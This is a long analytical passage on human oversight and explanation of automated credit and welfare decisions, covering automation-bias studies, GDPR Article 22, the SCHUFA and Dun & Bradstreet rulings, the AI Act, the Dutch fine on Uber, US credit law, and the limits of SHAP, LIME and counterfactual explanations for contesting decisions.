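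By this standard, "the March payslip is missing" is a useful explanation for a benefits official, who can look for it. A loan officer can't check a SHAP value of −0.2625 for income against the file. The officer can check whether the recorded income is correct, but not whether it should have had that weight.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several of these "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. An office that chose its software by staff satisfaction might therefore reject the more effective design.

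*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had little confidence, the kind an office would reasonably pass to a person. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76. This difference between the two sets did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A benefits office could copy this method by having an official establish the claimant's household and income from the documents before anyone looks at the score.

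Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had miscalculated some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Unlike participants in most experiments, they had information from the call and other records. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson discussed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The drift alone doesn't show whether the judges had noticed bad advice or returned to old habits.

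### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Explanations also affect the people who receive decisions. University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

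| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanation and trust. The researchers see explanation as a way for courts to strengthen their legitimacy, and courts owe people reasons. But the reported results don't show that people became better at telling a sound ruling from a mistaken one. If explanations discourage appeals equally whether the ruling was sound or mistaken, people with good grounds for appeal will lose their remedy and the court will hear about fewer of its errors.

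How people respond to an imagined ruling is weak evidence of what they would do after losing their home or benefits. A court could learn more by tracking how many people appeal after each kind of explanation, and how many of those appeals succeed. It would be good if an explanation reduced only hopeless appeals, but trust scores can't show whether it also reduced justified ones.

### Green's case against oversight rules

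A rule that requires people to supervise machines may do harm if people often supervise them badly. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), where he reviewed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its model by saying that a person always makes the final decision, and whoever bought the model no longer has to show that it is fit for use.

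Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Under such a rule, a city like Rotterdam would have had to test whether its officials could recognise wrongly flagged recipients before it sent anyone to their homes.

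People at the Pennsylvania hotline did catch errors, which is a reply to Green but doesn't refute him, because he asks agencies for that kind of evidence. A stronger objection is that unaided people are also biased, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were when they had no AI. A demanding approval process could leave claimants with worse human decisions while the agency waits for approval. Requiring the same evidence for the old procedure and comparing the two would be fairer.

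Someone whose file contains another person's default needs an official with the authority to correct it, even if human review barely improves average accuracy. Green's argument is therefore a better reason not to rely on review alone than to remove it.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion afterward focused on the pilots' mistakes.

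The loan officer who refused the applicant after two minutes could easily end up in the same position. The officer's name is in the log, but the manager who set a target of 200 files a day may not appear in any record of the case. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

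Elish's critics could answer that operators are sometimes at fault, and that an official who expects no blame has less reason to read the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, noting that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. But blame can only encourage care that the official is able to take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to someone who understood the system and could influence it. If the official lacked the time, training or authority to refuse the model's advice, that person is further up the organisation.

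A bank can log, alongside each decision, how many cases the officer handled that day, which documents they could see and whether managers had penalised earlier overrides. An investigator could then tell whether the officer was careless or the job was impossible to do properly.

### What counts as human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a social benefit. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

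A controller can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an employee sign off on automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that European data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit bureau may then fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer at the lender signs the refusal.

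Neither test sets a numerical threshold. To show that its officers really decide, a bank could produce evidence of how often they depart from the score, why, and how often they turn out to be right. A 5% override rate wouldn't prove rubber-stamping, because good recommendations should rarely need overriding. An officer who accepted every recommendation in an exercise that included deliberate errors would be much harder to defend.

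The Dutch data protection authority has tried to define meaningful human involvement more precisely. Its draft guidance, put out for consultation in March 2025, required assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to do so when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The final guidance, published in July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A benefits official who sees only the score and its explanation therefore couldn't comply, even by reading both carefully.

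Such rights also depend on people knowing about them. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and give them the support they need.

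A vendor could therefore satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with a good interface and clear instructions, while the bank breached Article 22 of the GDPR by giving its officers no time to use them. Article 22 already applies, but the AI Act's duties for credit scoring do not yet.

Given the experiments, awareness is a modest requirement. Even when explicitly warned about discrimination, the hiring and lending professionals were no less likely to follow the generic models than the fair ones. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It calls on lawmakers to require tests of human oversight.

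An office could run such a test fairly easily by mixing files with known answers into the normal workload and counting how many wrong flags officials clear and how many correct ones they keep. These two rates separated useful review from random overrides in the example of 1,000 claims. Officials shouldn't know which files are part of the test, and the files should include errors they could find from the evidence they normally have.

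### The Dutch fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for failing to tell them enough about those decisions. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

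The decision concerns conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software could suspend drivers for apparently taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, or for accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary suspensions and, according to the authority, sometimes to permanent ones. CNIL (2026), in *Automated decisions*, says that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were blocked.

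Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to object. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number doesn't include all the drivers the software suspended temporarily, who also lost income. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

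Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Even if the fine stands, other companies will learn little from it about how much human review is enough, because the Dutch authority found none at all. It would be harder to judge a platform whose staff approved each suspension in ten seconds.

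The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their overall position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own.

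## The legal duty to explain a decision

An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan may want to know how the software reached its score, or what grounds the bank had for refusing. Lawyers argued for almost nine years over whether the GDPR requires anyone to answer either question, until a case about a €10 phone contract settled the matter in 2025.

### Whether the right existed

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation would create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the following year that the regulation contained no such right. It mentions explaining a decision already taken only in recital 71, and recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding. The European Parliament's earlier draft had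 included explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Articles 13 to 15 do give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took to mean a general description of the system.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining its individual decisions. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who understood it well enough could work out why it produced a particular result. They added that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can understand it and it helps them exercise their other rights.

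The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely took their side in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The judges compared translations of "meaningful", which is rendered as useful in Dutch and relevant in Romanian, and found these senses complementary. They also reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their Article 22 rights to state their view of it and contest it, and they found support for this reading in Recital 71. The judges didn't discuss the wording that legislators had dropped, which was probably the best argument on the other side.

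The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) is tied to the automated decisions covered by Article 22, so an applicant may have no claim to one if a loan officer really weighs the file and decides. The words "at least in those cases" leave room for a wider duty, but the CJEU had no need to consider one.

### Who owes the explanation

A credit bureau calculates a score and a lender acts on it, so each can send the applicant to the other for an explanation. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, long argued that it made no decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, which began when someone who had been refused a loan asked the bureau about their score.

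The CJEU had to decide whether SCHUFA's credit scores counted as decisions under Article 22. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the scores automatically, or that refusing credit is serious enough for the article to apply (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The CJEU therefore treated the score itself as the decision wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it.

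The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau could withhold an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't supply one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. Under the ruling, the bureau, which knows the calculation, has to explain it.

But the ruling makes the bureau's duty depend on the lender's behaviour. An applicant has to show that the lender relied heavily on the score, but the lender holds the evidence. In a case that reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court in June 2026, a mail-order company could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by instalments because of either a bureau's negative report or its own internal score (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). The customer sees the same refusal either way.

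### The ten-euro contract

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had concluded from an automated assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that D&B had already told her enough, although D&B had told her nothing more since the ruling.

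D&B had said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge suspected that the information was simply untrue. It appointed an expert to list what D&B would have to disclose for her to check it:

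| What the expert wanted disclosed | What CK could have done with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | Look for wrong entries |
| The mathematical formula | Recalculate the score |
| The value she received for each factor | See which factors had counted against her |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | Check that D&B had given her the right values |
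| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that D&B had treated other people the same way |

The CJEU didn't adopt the list. It held that D&B has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse D&B from this duty. "A complex mathematical formula" on its own isn't concise and intelligible enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. D&B also has to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one it gave the phone company.

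For profiling like D&B's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Such a statement resembles a counterfactual explanation. In the invented two-input model, the bank could tell the applicant that a stable income would have raised the score from 0.3 to 0.9 and led to approval, and that arrears would have lowered it to 0.2. Most people could follow that more easily than f = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.3ab, though the formula contains more information.

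But one applicant can have many counterfactuals, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing among them. A bureau could satisfy a court with true statements about minor inputs and leave out the one that would embarrass it. A court that accepts counterfactuals as an explanation should therefore ask how the bureau chose them.

The words "actually applied" also matter for post-hoc methods. If a bank sent out the inaccurate LIME explanation of the invented model as an account of its procedure, it would be describing a rule it doesn't use. The CJEU didn't discuss particular methods, but its wording gives claimants a good argument against any approximation whose errors the company hasn't measured.

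The expert wanted CK to be able to catch D&B in a false statement, whereas the CJEU wanted her to understand the decision. A short, readable explanation is harder to check than a formula. CK can still check her data, because the general right to a copy of one's personal data applies whether or not a machine made the decision. That older right is more useful to an applicant with somebody else's default on file, because the copy will show the false entry.

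### What happens when a company claims a trade secret

Austrian law had normally refused people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because a national law can't fix in advance the outcome of a balance that somebody has to strike case by case. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets, or other people's data, must now do the following:

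1. Hand the information to the data protection authority or court, without deciding for itself what to withhold.
2. Let that body weigh the company's interest, or the other people's, against the applicant's.
3. Give the applicant as much as that body orders, which may be all of it or only part.

This puts the claim of secrecy before a forum in Bovens's sense, a body that can see the material and rule on the claim. The authority's staff must keep what they see confidential, so the company loses little by showing them the formula. The same body could also run CK's data through the calculation to check whether D&B had told the truth, as the expert had wanted her to be able to do herself.

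The procedure is so slow, though, that few people would pursue it over a phone contract. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### SCHUFA before Germany's highest civil court

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on four cases brought against SCHUFA. The claimants had received letters in 2023 that listed their stored data, the scores sent to companies over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data. They wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered it to tell them more. SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases, which now return to Dresden. Headlines reported a victory for the company.

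The written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that where a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. A lower court, the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, had already held that a bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets don't remove that duty (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

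SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had not properly established that each score was decisive. Producing a score doesn't by itself create a duty to explain it. The claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, but the federal judges made this fairly easy. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the claimant at first only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company turned the person down soon afterwards. A court will then presume that the score was the reason. According to Rijo, the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

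The presumption deals with most of the difficulty the CJEU left, because a refused customer can usually show two dates but can't obtain a bank's internal files. It helps less with the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers who ask about themselves. No company receives that score, and the judges doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers it.

Where the duty applies, the 2023 letters gave too little detail. The Dresden court must decide how much more SCHUFA must provide, and the claimants have to reword two requests that were too vague. The four judgments therefore establish that a formula's secrecy doesn't justify refusing to explain a decision, but it is still undecided what an adequate letter must contain.

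In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption, which she calls a "lightning and thunder rule". But she objects that people can inspect the calculation only after being refused a loan or a flat, and that this reduces a right of democratic control to a tool for limiting damage. This is a fair criticism of what the GDPR now provides in Germany, because a person who checked before applying could correct an error before it affected the decision.

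### Germany's new scoring rules

A German statute has since met much of that objection. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains its text. Anyone who produces a credit score must, on request, tell the person concerned:

- which of their personal data and which criteria went into the score
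- how heavily the most influential criteria, and categories of criteria, count relative to one another
- how much the particular score can tell a lender
- which scores exist and who received them

The text doesn't require a refusal first, and it seems to cover scores that no lender has seen. The company must keep the information for a year, twice the minimum for logs under the AI Act.

The statute also bars scores from using a person's age, sex, name, address, social network data and bank account transactions, as well as sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. SCHUFA's 2023 letters had listed date of birth, gender and, in some circumstances, address among its data types. A credit bureau may count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, for example if a court has confirmed it, or if the debtor ignored two written reminders and never disputed it. These limits protect people who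 never ask for an explanation, and an authority can enforce them by inspecting the list of inputs.

The duty to disclose weightings suits scorecards better than more complicated models. In the invented model, a stable income adds 0.3 for people in arrears and 0.6 for everyone else, so income has no single weight. A bureau with such a model could report an average as the "weighting", but the average would depend on the reference group, the people whose scores it includes, and section 37a doesn't specify one. SCHUFA has introduced a score based on twelve published criteria, which should make its disclosures easier.

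### What lenders and users of AI owe

Section 37a came with Germany's implementation of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from the same day. Article 18(8) of the directive covers loan decisions more broadly than the GDPR does. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review by a person. Applicants rely on their own country's law implementing the directive.

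Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right against deployers. It applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

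| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 18(8) credit directive | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output |
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be the credit bureau | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
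| Can a human decision-maker remove the duty? | Yes, if the person really decides | No | Not if they rely on the output |

The GDPR gives companies a slight incentive to describe their decisions as human, because a decision outside Article 22 may not have to be explained. The other two laws largely remove that incentive, but they don't necessarily apply to the bureau. A lender that bought a score may be able to say how much it relied on the score but not how the bureau calculated it, so a refused applicant may need to ask both the lender and the bureau.

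Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that Article 86 has no role in credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive covers the subject. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive protects only consumers, which excludes a self-employed plumber borrowing to buy a work van. Article 86 could still help the plumber, because the AI Act's list covers the creditworthiness of any natural person. The article matters most for public benefits, which the credit directive doesn't cover. A welfare recipient in a city like Rotterdam could ask what part a model had played in selecting them for investigation, provided a court accepted that being investigated affects a person significantly.

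It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the Act's original timetable, it applied from 2 August 2026. The postponement to December 2027 was meant for the high-risk rules in Chapter III, and Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right may already exist. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III. A deployer who received a request today would probably reply that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, and a court might well agree.

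The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, but the change is not yet law. It concerns when a company may automate a decision, so it would not in itself abolish the duty to explain one.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This duty applies to any refusal, whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards is not specific enough.

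The official commentary on Regulation B addresses several problems that European courts are only now beginning to consider. It says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the real reasons, and can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant might not see its relevance.

The commentary also describes ways to pick the main reasons from a scorecard. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, although they can produce different reasons. Users of SHAP also choose a reference group, and American credit law has given lenders that freedom for decades.

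A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would do more to help the applicant whose report shows a false default. If a lender refuses credit because of a credit report, it has to name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute its contents. Unlike the European directive, American law doesn't generally entitle applicants to have a person review the decision, but they can sue a lender that fails to give proper reasons.

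In 2022 the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that lenders could not use a model too complicated for them to explain. The agency can withdraw its guidance, but the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons and has no exception for complicated models.

States have begun to extend the duty to explain beyond credit. A Minnesota privacy law in force since July 2025 lets people question the result of profiling behind a significant decision. They can learn the reason for the result, what they might have done to get a different one, and what data the company used. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. Rules from California's privacy agency will require businesses to explain certain automated decisions from January 2027. Both states largely exempt lending data that federal financial law already covers, so their rules don't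 change much for people who are refused loans. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

### Whether the law should ask for justification

Górski argues that most of this effort is misdirected. Suppose a bank tells a 55-year-old man that his age contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that it would have approved him at 50. Both statements may be accurate, but he can't tell from them whether the bank was allowed to consider his age or why age should matter. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful.

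Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds that support it. A judge may reach a verdict by intuition, but an appeal court examines the written reasons. Górski wants the right to explanation to work in the same way, so that a lender would have to give legal grounds as well as a technical account.

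For credit, the directive already sets a standard for justifying a decision. Article 18(3) requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. Under that rule, a lender might justify a refusal by explaining that the applicant has €150 a month left after rent and existing debts, and that the new instalment would be €220. The applicant can dispute every part of that explanation, which they couldn't do with a SHAP value.

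The best reply is that a sound justification can have had nothing to do with the decision, like the missing payslips that a model flagged only for claimants with foreign-sounding names. A bank whose model marks down certain districts could often find a respectable budgetary reason in a refused applicant's file. To guard against this, Regulation B requires the actual reasons, and the CJEU asks for the principles "actually applied".

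Górski doesn't propose to abolish technical explanations, so the reply is mainly about which kind of explanation should come first. The law could require a lender to give lawful grounds and show that they influenced the outcome. If the letter cites a shortfall of €70 a month, for example, an auditor can rerun the model without the shortfall and see whether the decision changes.

### Rating explanation methods against the AI Act

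Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, approach the problem from the engineers' side, asking which explanation methods could help a company comply. They searched 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept those that at least ten surveys mentioned. A legal expert on the team identified what the Act demands at three points: the provider's technical documentation, the instructions for deployers, and the explanation owed to an affected person under Article 86. The team then rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined the ratings into a score for each duty, giving more weight to properties that the law seemed to require. Four of the methods, with five of the seven ratings, came out as follows:

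| Method | Names only inputs that mattered | Leaves out none that mattered | Covers the full reasoning | Stable | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The comparison helps rule out methods. LIME is rated 1 for stability, meaning that a small, irrelevant change in an applicant's file might produce different reasons. A bank that relies on LIME alone would find this hard to defend. The comparison also gives lawyers and engineers a shared list of properties to discuss, which the compliance teams Wang and Groth interviewed often lacked.

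But the ratings are judgements based on the literature, and they compare the methods only with one another. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers revised all of them. They warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. SHAP's top marks apply to exact values, which companies often can't compute. The marks are also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which the main reasons SHAP gave changed from one run to the next.

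A rating for a method also can't reflect how a particular bank uses it, including which reference group the bank chooses. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision, so a court would judge the letter the applicant received. Before adopting any method, a bank would learn more by generating a few hundred of these letters from its own model, changing the inputs listed in them, and counting how often the decision changes as the letter implies.

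## Evidence that can overturn a decision

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant, "With a stable income, you would have been approved." An applicant without a stable income can take this as advice and seek recourse, which means accepting the decision and changing their situation to get a better decision. But if the applicant had a stable income all along, the bank's statement is evidence of a mistake. The applicant can then contest the decision, which means claiming that it was wrong and asking the bank to reverse it.

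In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that people seeking recourse usually need different facts from people alleging discrimination. The first group needs to know about things they can change, such as savings, and the second about things they can't, such as race or age, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of proof. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it justifies a review, and the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision.

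### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, compare the decision a person received with two kinds of correct decision. For a loan, 1 means approve and 0 means refuse:

| Decision | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Approve the people who will in fact repay |
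| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve if enough people with the same true details repay |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve if the bank's model gives a high enough score to the details on file |

Here y is 1 if the person will repay, τ is the cut-off, p(x) is the true probability that someone with details x repays, p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability, and x̃ is what the file contains. An actual decision can therefore go wrong because of an error in the model or the file. Even with a perfect model and a perfect file, a bank with a cut-off of 80% would refuse everyone in a group of whom 70% would repay. These refusals would all be epistemically correct, but seven in ten would be normatively wrong because the person would have repaid.

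"Correct" means only that a decision fits the decision maker's aims. If Rotterdam's model flagged someone for an honest mistake, the flag was correct by the city's own label. Freiesleben and colleagues leave disputes about aims, cut-offs and discrimination to others. This narrower scope lets them make arguments that a bank can't reject without abandoning its own standards.

They rank possible complaints by strength:

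- Normative contestability: the bank refused someone who would have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability: the bank refused someone whose true details warranted approval.
- Somewhere contestability: the bank's model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar details.
- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model gives someone with similar details a wrong score, which may not affect any decision.

Only the top two give the applicant grounds for reversal.

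### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German loan records. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight. Something is clearly wrong, since asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower. But the bank could reply that the mistake lies in the approval at 1,382. (The tree was also a poor one. It was right in 68% of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.)

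An artificial example shows why the bank's reply might be correct. It has one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and could stand for financial security. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the cut-off for approval is 0.5. The bank's faulty model gives a score of 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve everyone with x above 0.5.

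1. Counterfactual. The model refuses someone at 0.2 but would approve them at 0.26. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong. Here it is the approval, because neither person should get a loan.
2. LIME. Around 0.6, the score falls as x rises, so LIME gives x a negative weight, although more security should help. This proves that some scores nearby are wrong, provided that LIME's squared error is smaller than the variation it attributes to x. The model gives this person 0.8 when the true figure is 0.6. Both exceed 0.5, so the approval is still correct.
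3. Anchor. For someone at 0.55, "approve between 0.25 and 0.75" is a perfectly precise anchor. It conflicts with the sound rule that the bank should refuse anyone below 0.5, so some approvals must be wrong. The approval at 0.55 is not one of them.

The LIME and anchor examples involve approvals, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. The informativeness theorems concerned what an explanation reveals about other people's scores. These examples show that even a faithful explanation may not reveal whether the decision it explains was right.

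The argument about anchors is limited, however, to cases like the example, where the sound rule covers the person's neighbours but not the person. If a correct rule covers the applicant's own details and requires approval, the refusal was wrong, and nobody needs an anchor to prove it. But few common-sense rules hold without exception. A high salary, for instance, may not make up for large debts.

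### Wrong details in the file

In the invented two-input model, the applicant scored 0.3 because the file recorded no stable income. If the applicant can prove that their income was stable, the correct score is 0.9 and the refusal is overturned. The bank's original explanation, that lack of a stable income led to the refusal, would still accurately describe how the model produced the original score.

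A correction helps only if it changes the outcome. For example, if a loan applicant has no stable income and their file wrongly lists arrears, removing the arrears might raise their score from 0.2 to 0.3, and the bank would still refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let people submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the resulting scores. Their argument for reversing a decision assumes that the model scores the corrected data properly, which a bank can hardly deny while it continues to use the model.

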